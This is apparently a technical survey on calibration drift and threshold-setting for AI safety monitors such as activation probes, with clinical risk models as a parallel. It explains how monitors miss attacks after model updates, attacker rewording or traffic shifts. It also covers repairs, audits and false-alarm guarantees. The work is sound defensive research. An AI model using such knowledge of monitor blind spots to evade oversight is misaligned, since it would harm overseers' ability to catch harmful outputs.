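In *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, Liberski, Żerdziński and colleagues (2026) looked for both kinds of drift in 25,344 admissions to Polish intensive care units between 2010 and 2020. They split the admissions into five periods of equal size and tested a model on each period after the first, fitting it each time to all the earlier periods. Across these tests, AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.80 and the slope between 0.99 and 1.19. In the last period, the intercept was −0.204, and the model predicted that 44.4% of patients would die when 40.5% did. Liberski and colleagues conclude that the level had drifted but the structure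 had not.

Yet the association with death changed over time for 22 of the 48 patient characteristics used as inputs. High blood pressure, for example, was associated with a lower risk of death at first and a higher risk later. The share of patients with that diagnosis on record rose from 37.5% to 61.1% over the decade, so the diagnosis probably no longer identified a group whose care was unusually well managed. Even in a model that accounted for the other characteristics, 15 of 37 associations varied over time.

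The calibration slope can stay near 1 even when individual weights change, because it describes the model's total score, where those changes can cancel out. Some groups of patients could still get the wrong risk. The test was also fairly easy, since the model always had data up to the period just before the one it predicted.

AI monitors show both kinds of drift. An intercept and a slope can describe most of the drift that Shire and Kim saw after released updates, but they can't describe the damage to ranking that Duan found after fine-tuning.

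### Watching for drift

The direct way to find calibration drift is to compare each prediction with its outcome as soon as the outcome is known. Jenkins and colleagues recommend doing this continuously and feeding the results back into the model, to shorten the delay between a change in the data and a correction. Some delay is unavoidable, because errors in a score that predicts events within 90 days take about 90 days to detect.

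Many teams therefore also compare incoming data with a reference set, which requires no outcomes. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI). The software divides a feature's reference values into ten bins of equal size, finds the share of new cases in each bin, and computes

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) · log(new share / old share).

By convention, a PSI above 0.2 triggers an alarm. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) tested this rule and several others on census data with 14 features. For 30 simulated days, Singh drew each day's batch from the reference data, so there was no drift and every alarm was false. The table gives the average number of days with an alarm.

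| Cases per day | PSI | Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | Classifier that separates old from new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 29 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

With 50 cases a day, the PSI rule raised an alarm every day. Chance explains much of this. With ten equal bins and n new cases, random variation gives an average PSI of about 9/n, or 0.18 when n is 50, which is almost at the threshold even when nothing has changed. A detector that raises few false alarms can also be a poor one. Maximum mean discrepancy, another method in the study, rarely raised a false alarm but missed nearly all the drift that Singh introduced.

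Comparing inputs can't replace checking outcomes. It would have shown that EuroSCORE's patients were getting older, but not that patients with the same characteristics had become less likely to die.

When outcomes are available, a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, can detect a small but lasting change:

C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + S_t − μ₀ − κ).

Here S_t is the latest value of the monitored quantity, such as predicted minus observed risk, μ₀ is its normal average, and κ is a small allowance for noise. The alarm goes off when the sum C_t reaches a threshold h. If μ₀ is 0.20, κ is 0.005, and S_t rises to 0.25 and stays there, C_t grows by 0.045 per period and passes a threshold of 0.31 after seven periods.

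In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) ran such a detector on synthetic patients. It tracked the gap in error rates between patients with different insurance, not calibration. In 48 runs, covering 16 diseases in three random cohorts, it caught 40 of the 48 shifts they introduced and raised 27 false alarms, all in one cohort. Seven of the eight misses were in another cohort. The software had set h from each run's normal variation, so the noisiest cohort got the highest thresholds and most of the misses. A drift detector's threshold, like the model it monitors, can therefore suit one population and fail on another.

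### When operators label only flagged cases

All these methods depend on knowing outcomes. A hospital records whether a patient died, whatever the model predicted. Other medical outcomes are less clear-cut. Van Calster and colleagues cite an example in which seven expert radiologists looked for pneumonia in 100 chest X-rays and all agreed on only 52. Still, the hospital usually has some outcome for patients at every level of risk, whereas the operator of an AI monitor mostly has labels for the cases that raised an alarm.

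The first section's monitor, before its update, shows how this distorts recalibration. Of 100,000 cases, 100 were harmful. The monitor caught 75 of these, missed 25, and raised 999 false alarms.

Suppose the operator treats the flagged cases as a sample of all traffic. Harmful cases make up 7% of the flagged cases but 0.1% of all traffic. Shifting the intercept to match the 7% multiplies every case's odds by 75, so a case at the threshold, whose true risk is 1.2%, is assigned a risk of 48%.

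Suppose instead that the operator records every unflagged case as benign. The 25 missed cases then count as evidence that scores below the threshold are safe. The refitted slope is too steep, and the detection rate appears to be 100%.

Flagged cases are still useful for estimating risk at the scores that trigger the alarm. If the alarm depends only on the score, the share of harmful cases among flagged cases that score 3 also holds for all cases that score 3. But anything the operator infers about scores below the threshold is extrapolation.

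The more dangerous error comes when the monitor gets worse. If harmful scores fall from N(3,1) to N(2,1), perhaps because attackers have changed their wording, the monitor catches 37 of 100 harmful cases instead of 75. The operator would see almost the same number of correct alarms if the monitor were as good as ever and the amount of harm had halved. An operator who goes by this count might therefore conclude that the traffic has become safer and lower every risk estimate, even though the monitor now misses 63 harmful cases instead of 25. The average score of the correct alarms would also fall, from 3.4 to 3.0, which could help the operator tell the two situations apart, but only with an assumption about the scores of the cases that the monitor missed.

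An operator can tell the two situations apart by auditing unflagged cases. Reviewers label a random sample of these cases, and the operator scales up the harm they find to estimate how much the monitor misses. This corrects the estimated base rate and detection rate, and the labels also provide data for recalibrating scores below the threshold.

It also requires many labels. In the original example, only about one in 4,000 unflagged cases is harmful. If reviewers label 3,000 and find no harm, the 95% upper limit on the harmful share is about 0.1%, which allows for up to 99 missed cases and a detection rate as low as 43%.

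Auditing more heavily just below the threshold makes better use of the reviewers' time. Suppose they label 10% of the cases that score between 1.5 and 2.326 and 0.1% of those that score lower. With about 660 labels, they can expect to find nearly two harmful cases, about eleven times as many as in a purely random audit of the same size. The operator corrects for the uneven sampling by counting each labelled case in the upper group as 10 cases and each one in the lower group as 1,000. The lower group needs at least a few audits because a new kind of attack may score close to zero.

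### When intervention hides the outcome

A successful treatment prevents the event that the model predicted. Van Calster and colleagues point out that the model estimates patients' risk without the treatment it prompts, and nobody observes what would have happened to the treated patients without that treatment.

Recalibrating a model to outcomes that treatment has changed can undo the benefit of that treatment. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 20% of a group of 1,000 patients will develop a complication without treatment. The hospital treats everyone whose predicted risk is above 15%, and treatment halves the number of complications from 200 to 100. An analyst who sees a predicted rate of 20% and an observed rate of 10% may lower the predictions to match. The next 1,000 such patients then get a predicted risk of 10% and no treatment, and 200 of them develop the complication.

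Blocking an AI agent's action has the same effect if the operator counts only harm that occurred. In the example with 100 harmful cases, the records would show 25 harms below the threshold and none above it. A logistic recalibration on those records would estimate the risk at a score of 3.0 as about 0.7%, when the true risk is 8%. Auditing unflagged cases doesn't help, because the missing outcomes are from flagged cases.

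A hospital can't observe how a treated patient would have fared without the treatment, but monitor operators can often find out whether what they blocked was harmful. A reviewer can read a blocked answer and judge it, even though no user received it. This works less well if the monitor stops an answer halfway through or blocks an agent after a few innocent-looking steps, because the part needed to judge harm was never produced. In those cases, the operator could let a random sample of blocked runs continue in an isolated copy of the system and label what the agent does there.

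## Re-setting thresholds after a new release

On the day a new AI model goes live, the monitor's operator has no outcomes from that model, so they can't recalibrate the monitor as a hospital recalibrates a risk model once it knows what happened to its patients. The operator still has older material, such as the benign prompts that set the threshold, the labelled prompts that trained the probe and perhaps some recent traffic. Six repairs use only this material, and they range from changing one number to replacing everything the probe takes as input. Almost all the evidence on them comes from activation probes on fairly small open-weight models.

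### Re-setting one threshold

The smallest fix is to keep the probe and change only the threshold. The operator needs access to the new model's activations and the text of the stored benign prompts, because the prompts' old scores are no use here.

1. Run the stored prompts through the new model, in the format that users' prompts will have.
2. Score them with the old probe.
3. Set the threshold at the lowest score that at most 1% of them reach, or whatever the target rate is.

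With 1,000 benign prompts and a 1% target for false alarms, the new threshold lies near the tenth-highest score. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), a paper on detecting inputs that attackers have altered to fool a classifier, gives a version of this rule with a guarantee. It sorts the n benign scores from lowest to highest, takes the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the target rate, and flags only scores above it. In this example, that is position 991. A new benign case then has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm, averaged over all the sets of prompts the operator might have drawn. The guarantee holds only if new benign cases come from the same population as the stored ones.

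Shire and Kim re-set the thresholds in the nine first-phase cells, where false-positive rates had mostly risen under frozen thresholds. Re-setting on stored prompts gave false-positive rates of 0.98 to 1.02 times the target. Fresh benign prompts from the same population worked equally well, giving 0.96 to 1.02 times the target. Re-setting also worked when a small neural network replaced the linear probe, bringing the false-positive rates in all nine cells within a factor of two of the target.

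Re-setting the threshold doesn't always restore the old detection rate. When Mistral-7B v0.1 went from base to chat model, the probe detected 35% of harmful prompts after the re-set, compared with 40% before the update. On a second dataset, detection fell from 71% to 63%. In the other seven cases, the detection rate stayed close to its old level or rose.

The loss can be larger if harmful and benign scores move differently. Suppose an update moves the example monitor's benign scores from N(0,1) to a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.2, but leaves its harmful scores at N(3,1). The threshold that restores 1% false positives is 3.29, and detection falls from 75% to 39%. Measuring this drop requires harmful prompts as well as benign ones.

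The stored prompts must also resemble the traffic that matters. *The Base Case*, the anonymous submission mentioned earlier, found that re-setting the threshold on benign inputs from a different population left the false-positive rate off target. Re-setting can also miss a rise in false positives confined to one kind of benign prompt, like the rise on XSTest after the update to Phi-3.5-mini.

Moving the threshold to the same number of standard deviations above the new benign mean, instead of counting, can work badly. Shire and Kim tried this on a different kind of monitor, which scores a prompt by its similarity to stored examples. On Qwen2.5 it reduced detection to almost zero at most layers, and on Mistral it produced 3 to 55 times the target rate of false positives. Counting takes no more work, since both methods need the same scores.

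When a text monitor reads answers, the first step produces new answers, and the new model may answer a harmless prompt badly. Somebody therefore has to check that the answers are benign before setting a threshold. The probe studies did not need this check because their probes scored only prompts.

### Mapping the whole scale

A company may use one score for several purposes, such as blocking a request at a high score and alerting staff at a lower one. Re-setting each threshold works, but then every piece of software that uses the score needs new thresholds. In *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, Berlin (2026) instead gives each release of a detector its own conversion from raw to published scores, so that a given published score always stands for the same false-positive rate.

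1. Run a benign set through the new release and sort the n raw scores from highest to lowest.
2. Assign the k-th highest score a false-positive rate of (k − 0.3175) / (n + 0.365).
3. Interpolate between these points, so that every raw score has an estimated rate.
4. Convert the rate to a published score with a fixed table, in which 10% is 0.10, 1% is 0.30, 0.1% is 0.50 and 0.01% is 0.70.

The formula in the second step gives a slightly lower rate than k/n, which is too high because the k-th highest score already exceeds most of the sample. For the tenth-highest of 1,000 scores, the formula gives 0.97% instead of 1%. Between the entries in the table, the published score changes linearly with the logarithm of the rate, so a rate of 0.3% becomes a score of about 0.40.

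In the worked example from the first section, a raw score of 2.326 marked the top 1% of benign cases before the update and the top 6.4% after it. On Berlin's scale, the published score for 2.326 would fall from 0.30 to 0.14, and a raw score of 3.29 would now get 0.30. A rule that alerts staff at 0.30 would need no change.

Berlin, who works at Cisco, tested the method on a credit-card fraud detector. The conversion used 59,706 legitimate transactions, and the last column gives the rates on 139,315 others.

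| Published score | Intended rate | Raw score | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10% | 0.0008 | 10.05% |
| 0.30 | 1% | 0.0036 | 1.02% |
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 0.0207 | 0.1005% |
| 0.70 | 0.01% | 0.9993 | 0.0093% |

Only about one legitimate transaction in 1,000 gets a raw score of 0.02 or higher. Converting the raw scores helps because 0.02 looks negligible on its own.

The last row is based on 13 transactions, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0.005% to 0.016%. It is also unclear how the reported rate on the legitimate transactions used for the conversion could be 0.01%. Berlin says that 24 of them tied for the highest score, which would mean that any threshold flagged either none of them or at least 0.04%. Ties matter far more for ratings from 1 to 10, which would give only ten published scores.

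In a test with one detector and one split of the data, the conversion was accurate on new cases from the same source, but Berlin did not carry the scale from one release to the next. The scale depends only on benign cases, so Berlin separately compares detection at a fixed false-positive rate before release.

### Equating school tests

Exam boards solved a similar problem long before. When a new form of a test replaces an old one, its questions may be slightly easier, so 30 marks on one form may not be worth 30 on the other. Equipercentile equating treats two marks as equal if they have the same percentile rank. If F(x) is the share of pupils who score x or less on the old form and G is the same function for the new form, then a mark of x corresponds to

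y = G⁻¹(F(x)).

This works directly if the same pupils sit both forms, or if pupils are assigned to forms at random. Usually, one group sits the old form in spring and another sits the new one in autumn, and the autumn group may be stronger. Both forms therefore include shared questions called anchor items. Suppose 30 marks on the spring form have the same rank among spring pupils as 12 marks on the anchor items, and 12 marks on the anchor items have the same rank among autumn pupils as 33 marks on the autumn form. Then 30 in spring is equivalent to 33 in autumn. Matching the forms without the anchor items might have given 35, because the effect of the autumn pupils' greater ability would have been attributed to an easier form.

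In monitoring, prompts correspond to pupils and model versions to test forms. If an operator runs the same stored prompts through the old and new models, it is as if the same pupils sat both forms, so the operator needs no anchor items. If the operator instead compares last month's traffic on the old model with this month's on the new one, the prompts may differ as well as the model, just as spring pupils may differ from autumn pupils.

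Exam boards also drop an anchor item once it has leaked. A stored prompt has leaked in the same sense if it ends up in the new model's training data, because the model may then process it differently from new prompts. This happened by accident in one of Shire and Kim's fine-tunes, whose training conversations contained 763 of the prompts in their datasets. The damage to the frozen probe remained when they removed those prompts, but an operator can't assume that removing leaked prompts will always leave the result unchanged.

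### Carrying a quantile across on live traffic

Operators without a benign set could try using unlabelled traffic. They would measure the share of recent traffic that reached the old threshold, then set the new threshold so that the same share reaches it on the new model. Shire and Kim tested this with 1,000 prompts, of which 1% were harmful. When the share of harmful prompts was the same before and after the update, false positives were 0.98 to 1.09 times the target. Some excess is expected because the method holds the total share of alarms constant, so if the new model's probe catches fewer harmful prompts, it flags more benign ones. A 9-point fall in detection would be enough to raise false positives to 1.09 times the target.

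The method fails when the traffic changes. In the worked example with no update at all, 100,000 cases of which 1% are harmful produce 990 false alarms and 750 correct ones, so 1.74% of traffic reaches the threshold. Now the harmful share rises to 5%. To keep the alarms at 1.74%, the method has to raise the threshold from 2.33 to 3.41:

| | Threshold | False alarms | Harmful cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|
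| 1% harmful | 2.33 | 990 | 750 of 1,000 |
| 5% harmful, threshold unchanged | 2.33 | 950 | 3,750 of 5,000 |
| 5% harmful, share of alarms held constant | 3.41 | 31 | 1,709 of 5,000 |

A wave of attacks therefore makes the monitor less sensitive, and this happened with the real probes too. When the harmful share rose from 1% to 5% between the two samples, false positives fell to between 0.12 and 0.31 times the target on the seven cells that used one dataset, and detection fell to 21–23%. At 25% harmful traffic, those probes caught at most 5% of harmful prompts.

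Replaying the same logged prompts through both models avoids the problem, because the harmful share can't change. If replaying isn't possible, the operator could borrow the idea of anchor items, though the probe studies don't test this. A text classifier that reads only the prompt scores it the same whichever model will answer. The operator could use these scores to reweight the new traffic until it resembles the old, then match quantiles. This would correct for a rise in attacks that the classifier recognises, but not for a new kind of attack that it scores as harmless.

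### Restandardizing the probe's inputs

The next repair replaces the old model's means and standard deviations, which the probe uses to rescale each activation coordinate before applying its weights. The operator measures new values by running reference prompts through the new model, and keeps the weights, the constant and the threshold. If the update only shifted and stretched each coordinate, this restores the old scores exactly. It can't undo a rotation, which mixes coordinates.

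The reference prompts must contain the same mix of harmful and benign cases as the probe's original training set, for the reason given in the section on cohorts. The operator can reuse the training prompts, so no new labels are needed.

For the updates that Shire and Kim studied, restandardizing has little advantage over re-setting the threshold. Replacing only the means achieved about 76% of the improvement, pooled over seven updates. New means shift every score by the same amount, so moving the threshold by that amount would have had the same effect. Restandardizing may be more useful when an update greatly changes the spread of some coordinates, because new standard deviations can change how the scores are ranked, which a new threshold can't do.

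### Realigning activations

Realignment tries to translate the new model's activations into the old model's. It needs unlabeled prompts and their activations on both models, so the operator has to save the old activations or keep the old model.

1. Run the same prompts through the old and new models and pair up the activations.
2. Fit a map A that turns each new activation into something close to its old partner.
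3. For every later case, apply A first and the old probe second.

Duan tested realignment on 216 combinations of model, task, update, layer and random seed. Realignment repaired the probe in all 111 cases where it had become stale enough to need repair, and the other 105 needed none. The repairs match the pattern of fragility described earlier, with 51 for personal information, 27 for harmful requests, 24 for high-stakes situations and 9 for requests to refuse. None of these probes needed new labels or retraining. The probes got worse when Duan deliberately paired the wrong activations or used a random rotation, so the improvement depends on a correct map.

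A probe counted as repaired if it regained half the AUROC it had lost or rose back above 0.70. Under this lenient rule, a probe that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.69 would pass at 0.71. The actual recovery was usually much better. Probes for personal information had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUROC, and the best maps restored them to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update.

Shire and Kim got a seemingly opposite result. They kept the old threshold and fitted two kinds of map on the stored benign prompts: a ridge map, which is a linear regression with a penalty on large weights, and a Procrustes map, which can only rotate or reflect the activations around their mean. The table shows how many of the nine cases in each group ended with a false-positive rate more than a factor of 1.5 from its target.

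| | Ridge | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|
| First-phase updates | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Second-phase updates | 9 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| LoRA fine-tunes | 9 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

Both results can hold because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. Suppose a map restores the old order of the example monitor's scores but compresses the scale by a fifth, so each score s becomes 0.8s. AUROC is still 0.983, and the repair counts as perfect by Duan's rule. But at the old threshold of 2.326, false positives fall from 1% to 0.18% and detection falls from 75% to 54%. Ridge maps tend to compress scores because the penalty pulls their output towards the average, though Shire and Kim's tests of that explanation gave mixed results.

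Realignment also had more to repair in Duan's study than in Shire and Kim's, where the ranking had held up. It makes sense to realign when the ranking has worsened and then re-set the threshold on the realigned scores. The two steps should use different benign prompts, because the guarantee in *A Few Large Shifts* requires finalizing the scoring method before scoring the threshold set.

It is unclear whether realignment restores ranking as reliably in other settings. Shire and Kim cite an anonymous submission that followed probes through the training stages of OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B. Realignment closed much of the gap between the frozen probe and a newly trained one, but it sometimes fell short and sometimes did worse than the frozen probe.

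### Distances to anchor examples

All these repairs assume that the new model descends from the old one. For an unrelated model, the operator can use the anchored probes of Bakker and Louizos, described earlier, which compare each case with a fixed set of reference examples. With anchors a₁ to a_k, the probe's inputs are the angles

r_j(x) = arccos( g(x) · g(a_j) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(a_j)‖) ), for j = 1, …, k,

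where g(x) joins the activations from all the model's layers into one long vector. Every model produces k angles, whatever its size. If one model's activations were simply a rotated copy of another's, all the angles would be identical, whereas an ordinary probe would fail. To move to a new model, the operator runs the anchors through it, computes the angles for each new case and applies the old probe. This needs no labels from the new model.

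The AUROCs reported earlier, 0.864 and 0.836 on two safety datasets, come from choosing among probes from five models. Bakker and Louizos picked the probe that did best on the other labelled models. A probe from an average source model reached 0.811 and 0.816. The drop in performance from using another model's probe is clearer in the detection rate at 10% false positives, which was 82% and 66% with a probe from the same model and 64% and 53% with the chosen probe from another. These detection rates use a threshold set on the new model's labelled test cases, so they don't show how well a threshold carried over from the old model would work.

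A probe transferred to a new model can fail completely without warning. A probe trained on another model to predict whether solutions to mathematics problems would be correct had an AUROC of only 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B. A probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B itself reached 0.79, so the information was there. On general-knowledge questions, a probe for correct answers reached 0.948 when moved from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to one with 70 billion, close to the 0.960 of a probe trained on the larger model, but only 0.505 when moved the other way. Changing the data along with the model is also risky. Probes trained on BeaverTails reached only 0.651 on Toxic-chat answers from other models, perhaps because real users' prompts lie further from the curated anchors.

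Anchors also help with ordinary updates. When Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on refusals, ordinary probes lost 4.8 to 9.8 points of AUROC, and anchored probes lost 0.1 to 4.2. Some of this advantage probably comes from using several layers, because each ordinary probe used only one. When anchored probes were also limited to one layer, they did worse than ordinary probes in all four fine-tunes of the larger model. Rerunning the anchors through the updated model did not reliably help, and after the longer fine-tunes of the smaller model it increased the loss from about 3.5 points to about 6. The operator should therefore keep the old anchor activations after an update, and rerun the anchors only for an unrelated model.

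### A release checklist

The evidence supports the following procedure for an activation probe. Without the realignment steps, it also suits a text monitor that scores answers, as long as someone checks the new answers to the stored prompts.

1. Before the release, save the text of the stored benign prompts, their activations on the old model and a small secret set of labelled harmful prompts. Protect all stored reference prompts from tampering, since every repair depends on them.
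2. Treat any change to the weights, the configuration or the prompt template as a new release. Moving the same weights to another type of GPU changed the false-positive rate by less than 0.3% in Shire and Kim's one test, so new hardware alone is a minor concern.
3. Run the benign prompts through the new model in its final prompt format, and count how many reach each threshold in use. A result at one threshold doesn't carry over to another. Of the 11 cells that were damaged at a 1% target, five were undamaged at 5%.
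4. Count separately for important kinds of benign traffic, including harmless prompts that sound alarming.
5. Run the labelled harmful prompts through the new model, and compare both AUROC and the detection rate with their old values. Benign prompts can't reveal a loss of detection.
6. If AUROC has held up, re-set the threshold or refit the score conversion. If it has fallen noticeably, for example by Duan's cut-off of 0.05, realign the activations first. If it is still low after that, train a new probe with labels from the new model.
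7. If the new model is unrelated to the old one, use an anchored probe only as a stopgap, and only after it has passed the test on labelled harmful prompts.
8. Check the final threshold on benign prompts that played no part in the repair, and measure detection again at that threshold. If detection is too low, the operator has to accept more false alarms or improve the probe.
9. Store the threshold together with the versions of the model, the probe and the prompt template. After the release, don't adjust it to keep the share of alarms constant, because a rise in alarms may be a rise in attacks. Have reviewers label a sample of the traffic to find out.

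## How many benign examples a threshold needs

A threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate on 1,000 stored benign prompts lies near the tenth-highest score, so the true rate depends partly on which prompts the operator stored.

### The true rate behind a 1% target

Let q be the score that a share x of all benign cases reach. The true false-positive rate is higher than x exactly when the threshold lies below q, which happens when fewer than ten of the 1,000 sampled scores reach q. Each sampled score reaches q with probability x, so

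P(true rate > x) = Σ C(1000, j) · x^j · (1 − x)^(1000 − j), summed over j = 0 to 9,

where C(1000, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of 1,000. For x = 1.5%, the sum is 6.8%. The same formula puts the true rate between 0.48% and 1.70% with 95% probability. Statisticians call this distribution Beta(10, 991), and for the r-th highest of n scores it is Beta(r, n + 1 − r). As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, only the ranks of the scores matter, so the result is the same for a probe and a text classifier if the cases are independent and no scores are tied.

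If an operator sets thresholds this way for 20 models, each with its own 1,000 benign cases, the chance that at least one has a true rate above 1.5% is 1 − 0.932^20, or about 76%. Larger samples help a great deal:

| Benign scores | Threshold | 95% range of true rate | Chance of exceeding 1.5% | Chance for at least one of 20 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Highest | 0.03% to 3.6% | 22% | 99% |
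| 1,000 | 10th-highest | 0.5% to 1.7% | 6.8% | 76% |
| 5,000 | 50th-highest | 0.7% to 1.3% | 0.1% | 2% |
| 10,000 | 100th-highest | 0.8% to 1.2% | under 0.01% | under 0.1% |

The precision of a measured false positive rate depends on how many benign scores reach the threshold. If r scores do, the relative uncertainty is about 1/√r, which is 32% for ten scores and 10% for a hundred. A target rate of 0.1%, such as the one Anthropic used for its classifiers, therefore needs 10,000 benign cases to be as precise as a 1% target with 1,000, since about ten scores reach the threshold in both cases.

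The last column assumes a separate sample for each model. If the operator runs the same stored prompts through all 20 models, their thresholds will tend to err in the same direction. In the extreme case where the models score every prompt identically, the chance that any model's rate exceeds 1.5% is only 6.8%, but if one exceeds it, all 20 do.

Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, measured how much the false-positive rate of a classifier for unwanted email varied with the sample used to set the threshold. With a 1% target, the standard deviation was 0.6 percentage points for thresholds set on 100 legitimate emails, 0.3 points for 500 and 0.2 points for 1,000. They recommend at least 1,000. The figure for 1,000 is probably too low, because they drew every sample from the same 2,000 emails, so the samples overlapped heavily. The Beta distribution gives 0.31 points for 1,000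 emails.

### 299 cases without an alarm

An operator may instead have a fixed threshold and want to check it on fresh benign cases. If the true false-positive rate is p, the chance that n independent cases raise no alarm is (1 − p)^n. For p = 1%, this falls below 5% once n reaches

log 0.05 / log 0.99 = 298.1,

so 299 cases without an alarm show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is at most 1%. To show a rate of at most 0.1% takes 2,995 cases, and at most 5% takes 59.

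The rule of three is a convenient approximation. If n cases contain no errors, it gives an upper bound of about 3/n on the error rate. Iyer (2015) introduces the rule in *Improving Biometric and Forensic Technology*, a presentation at NIST, using the example of a matching algorithm that made no false matches in 1,000 comparisons. The upper bound on the algorithm's false match rate is then 0.3%.

The test is hard to pass, even for a monitor that meets the limit. A monitor with a true rate of 0.5%, half the limit, gets through 299 cases without an alarm only 22% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.1% does so 74% of the time. Allowing one alarm raises the required sample from 299 to 473. The operator must decide beforehand how many alarms to allow, because adding cases after an unwelcome alarm would invalidate the 95% confidence level.

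### A guarantee on average and a guarantee for one threshold

The rule from *A Few Large Shifts* in the previous section, which Bista and colleagues also use, is a form of conformal prediction, a family of methods that derive guarantees from the ranks of scores. With 1,000 stored scores and a 1% target, the rule flags a new score only if it is above the tenth-highest stored score. Averaged over the samples the operator might have drawn, its false-positive rate is 10/1001, just under 1%.

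*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the guarantee controls only this average, and that the tail of the Beta distribution determines how often an operator gets an unlucky sample. By the formula above, 46% of such thresholds have a true rate above 1%.

In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016), Tong, Feng and Li set a threshold on each of 1,000 simulated datasets so that at most 5% of its benign cases were false positives. Only about half of the thresholds had an actual false positive rate below 5%, and cross-validation was no better.

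Neyman–Pearson classification limits one kind of error and minimizes the other within that limit. Tong and colleagues give a procedure that picks the lowest threshold for which the probability of a true false-positive rate above a target α, computed with the formula above, is at most a small value δ. With 1,000 benign scores, α = 1% and δ = 5%, this is the fifth-highest score. To cover 20 models at once, the operator can divide the 5% equally among them, giving each 0.25%. The table shows how this would affect the example monitor from the first section.

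| Guarantee | Threshold among 1,000 scores | Average false-positive rate | Detection at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1% on average | 10th-highest | 1.0% | 75% |
| At most 1% for one model, with 95% probability | 5th-highest | 0.5% | 66% |
| At most 1% for all 20 models, with 95% probability | 2nd-highest | 0.2% | 55% |

With 10,000 benign scores, the threshold that meets the guarantee for one model would be the 84th-highest score, and detection would be 73%. The small sample therefore causes much of the loss in detection.

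With fewer than 299 benign scores, even a threshold set at the highest score can't guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 1% with 95% probability, so the procedure returns no threshold. For an agent that used a web application, Gao had only 23 independent benign cases for setting the threshold, but a 5% limit needs 59 and a 10% limit needs 29. Gao therefore left the monitor unable to raise an alarm and did not count the resulting absence of false alarms as a success.

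Both guarantees reduce detection more when scores are coarse. Claude Sonnet 4 gave only 11 different scores across Bista and colleagues' emails. A threshold set for 1% false positives on validation data flagged 4.0% of legitimate test emails, probably because many emails shared the score at the threshold. The conformal rule moved the threshold to the next usable score, which reduced false positives to 0.8% and detection from 93.8% to 87.5%. With GPT-4o, the same change reduced false positives from 1.5% to 0.1%, but detection fell from 88.7% to 56.4%, and Bista and colleagues would reject that monitor. Averaging three GPT-4o runs at a nonzero temperature produced 105 different scores and raised detection under the conformal rule to 73.2%.

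### One threshold for a whole answer

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) applies both kinds of guarantee to monitors that follow an answer or conversation as it unfolds. A separate model gives a safety score after each step, with lower scores meaning more danger. The monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold, which is the same at every step. Because the false-positive rate is calculated over whole sequences, it already accounts for the extra chances of a false alarm in longer ones.

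For the guarantee on average, they choose the most sensitive threshold for which

(false alarms among n safe sequences + 1) / (n + 1)

is within the target, which is the conformal rule again. For the high-probability guarantee, they compute an upper confidence bound on the false-positive rate and require the bound to be within the target.

They compared these thresholds with two sequential hypothesis tests. At each step, the tests estimate how many times more likely the scores so far are for a bad sequence than for a good one, and raise an alarm when that ratio is large enough. One task was to catch wrong solutions that Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B gave to mathematics problems. The others were to catch harmful content in red-team conversations and in single-turn exchanges.

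The simple thresholds kept false alarms within their targets, but one sequential test exceeded its 5% and 10% targets on Mistral. The sequential tests caught more of the wrong mathematics solutions, but much later than the simple thresholds, which raised the alarm after about half the solution. On harmful content, one sequential test caught the most red-team conversations, and the simple thresholds caught the most single-turn cases.

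The quality of the scores mattered more than the choice of method. Detection was close to 100% on the single-turn exchanges, where the scoring model had been trained for the task, but stayed below 80% on the red-team conversations, which Llama Guard scored. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the scoring model for Mistral's mathematics with Mistral's own token probabilities, detection at a 30% false-positive target fell from over 90% to about 50%. That comparison used targets from 5% to 50%, so it provides little evidence about monitors that must keep false positives at 1% or less. The guarantees also hold only if the labelled sequences are exchangeable with the ones the monitor will score in use.

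### Exchangeability and model updates

If the next benign score is equally likely to take any rank when added to 1,000 stored benign scores, it has a 10 in 1,001 chance of being among the top ten. Scores are exchangeable if reordering them doesn't change their joint probabilities, as is true of independent draws from one population. The conformal guarantee needs only exchangeability, but the Beta distribution and the high-probability guarantee also need independence.

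A model update breaks exchangeability because the stored scores come from the old model and the next score comes from the new one. If the update raised benign scores, the next benign score is more likely to rank near the top of the stored scores. In the first section's example, it exceeds the old threshold 6.4% of the time instead of 1%. Storing more scores from the old model doesn't help, because they would only make the estimate of the old threshold more precise.

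Running the stored prompts through the new model makes all the scores comparable again. Shire and Kim note that a threshold set on these new scores could have a finite-sample guarantee if the prompts come from the same population as the traffic. Bista and colleagues recommend rescoring and setting a new threshold after any change to the monitor's model or prompt.

Rescoring can't correct for a difference between stored prompts and real traffic. Bista and colleagues set one classifier's threshold to flag 1% of legitimate emails from the Enron collection, but the classifier flagged 2.1% of legitimate emails from another collection. Gao set an activation monitor's threshold on 100 benign cases, with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate would be at most 8.9%. On new tasks, the monitor flagged 14 of 75 benign cases (18.7%). If both sets had come from the same population, the chance of a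 count that high would have been less than 0.2%.

### Many transcripts, few independent cases

A sample can also contain much less information than its size suggests. Khazem (2026), in *Identities, Not Pairs*, studied systems that decide whether two images show the same object. Engineers often set the threshold using every pair of images of different objects, and 1,000 objects give 499,500 such pairs. But each object appears in 999 of them, so one that resembles many others, like a wolf in speaker recognition, raises hundreds of scores at once.

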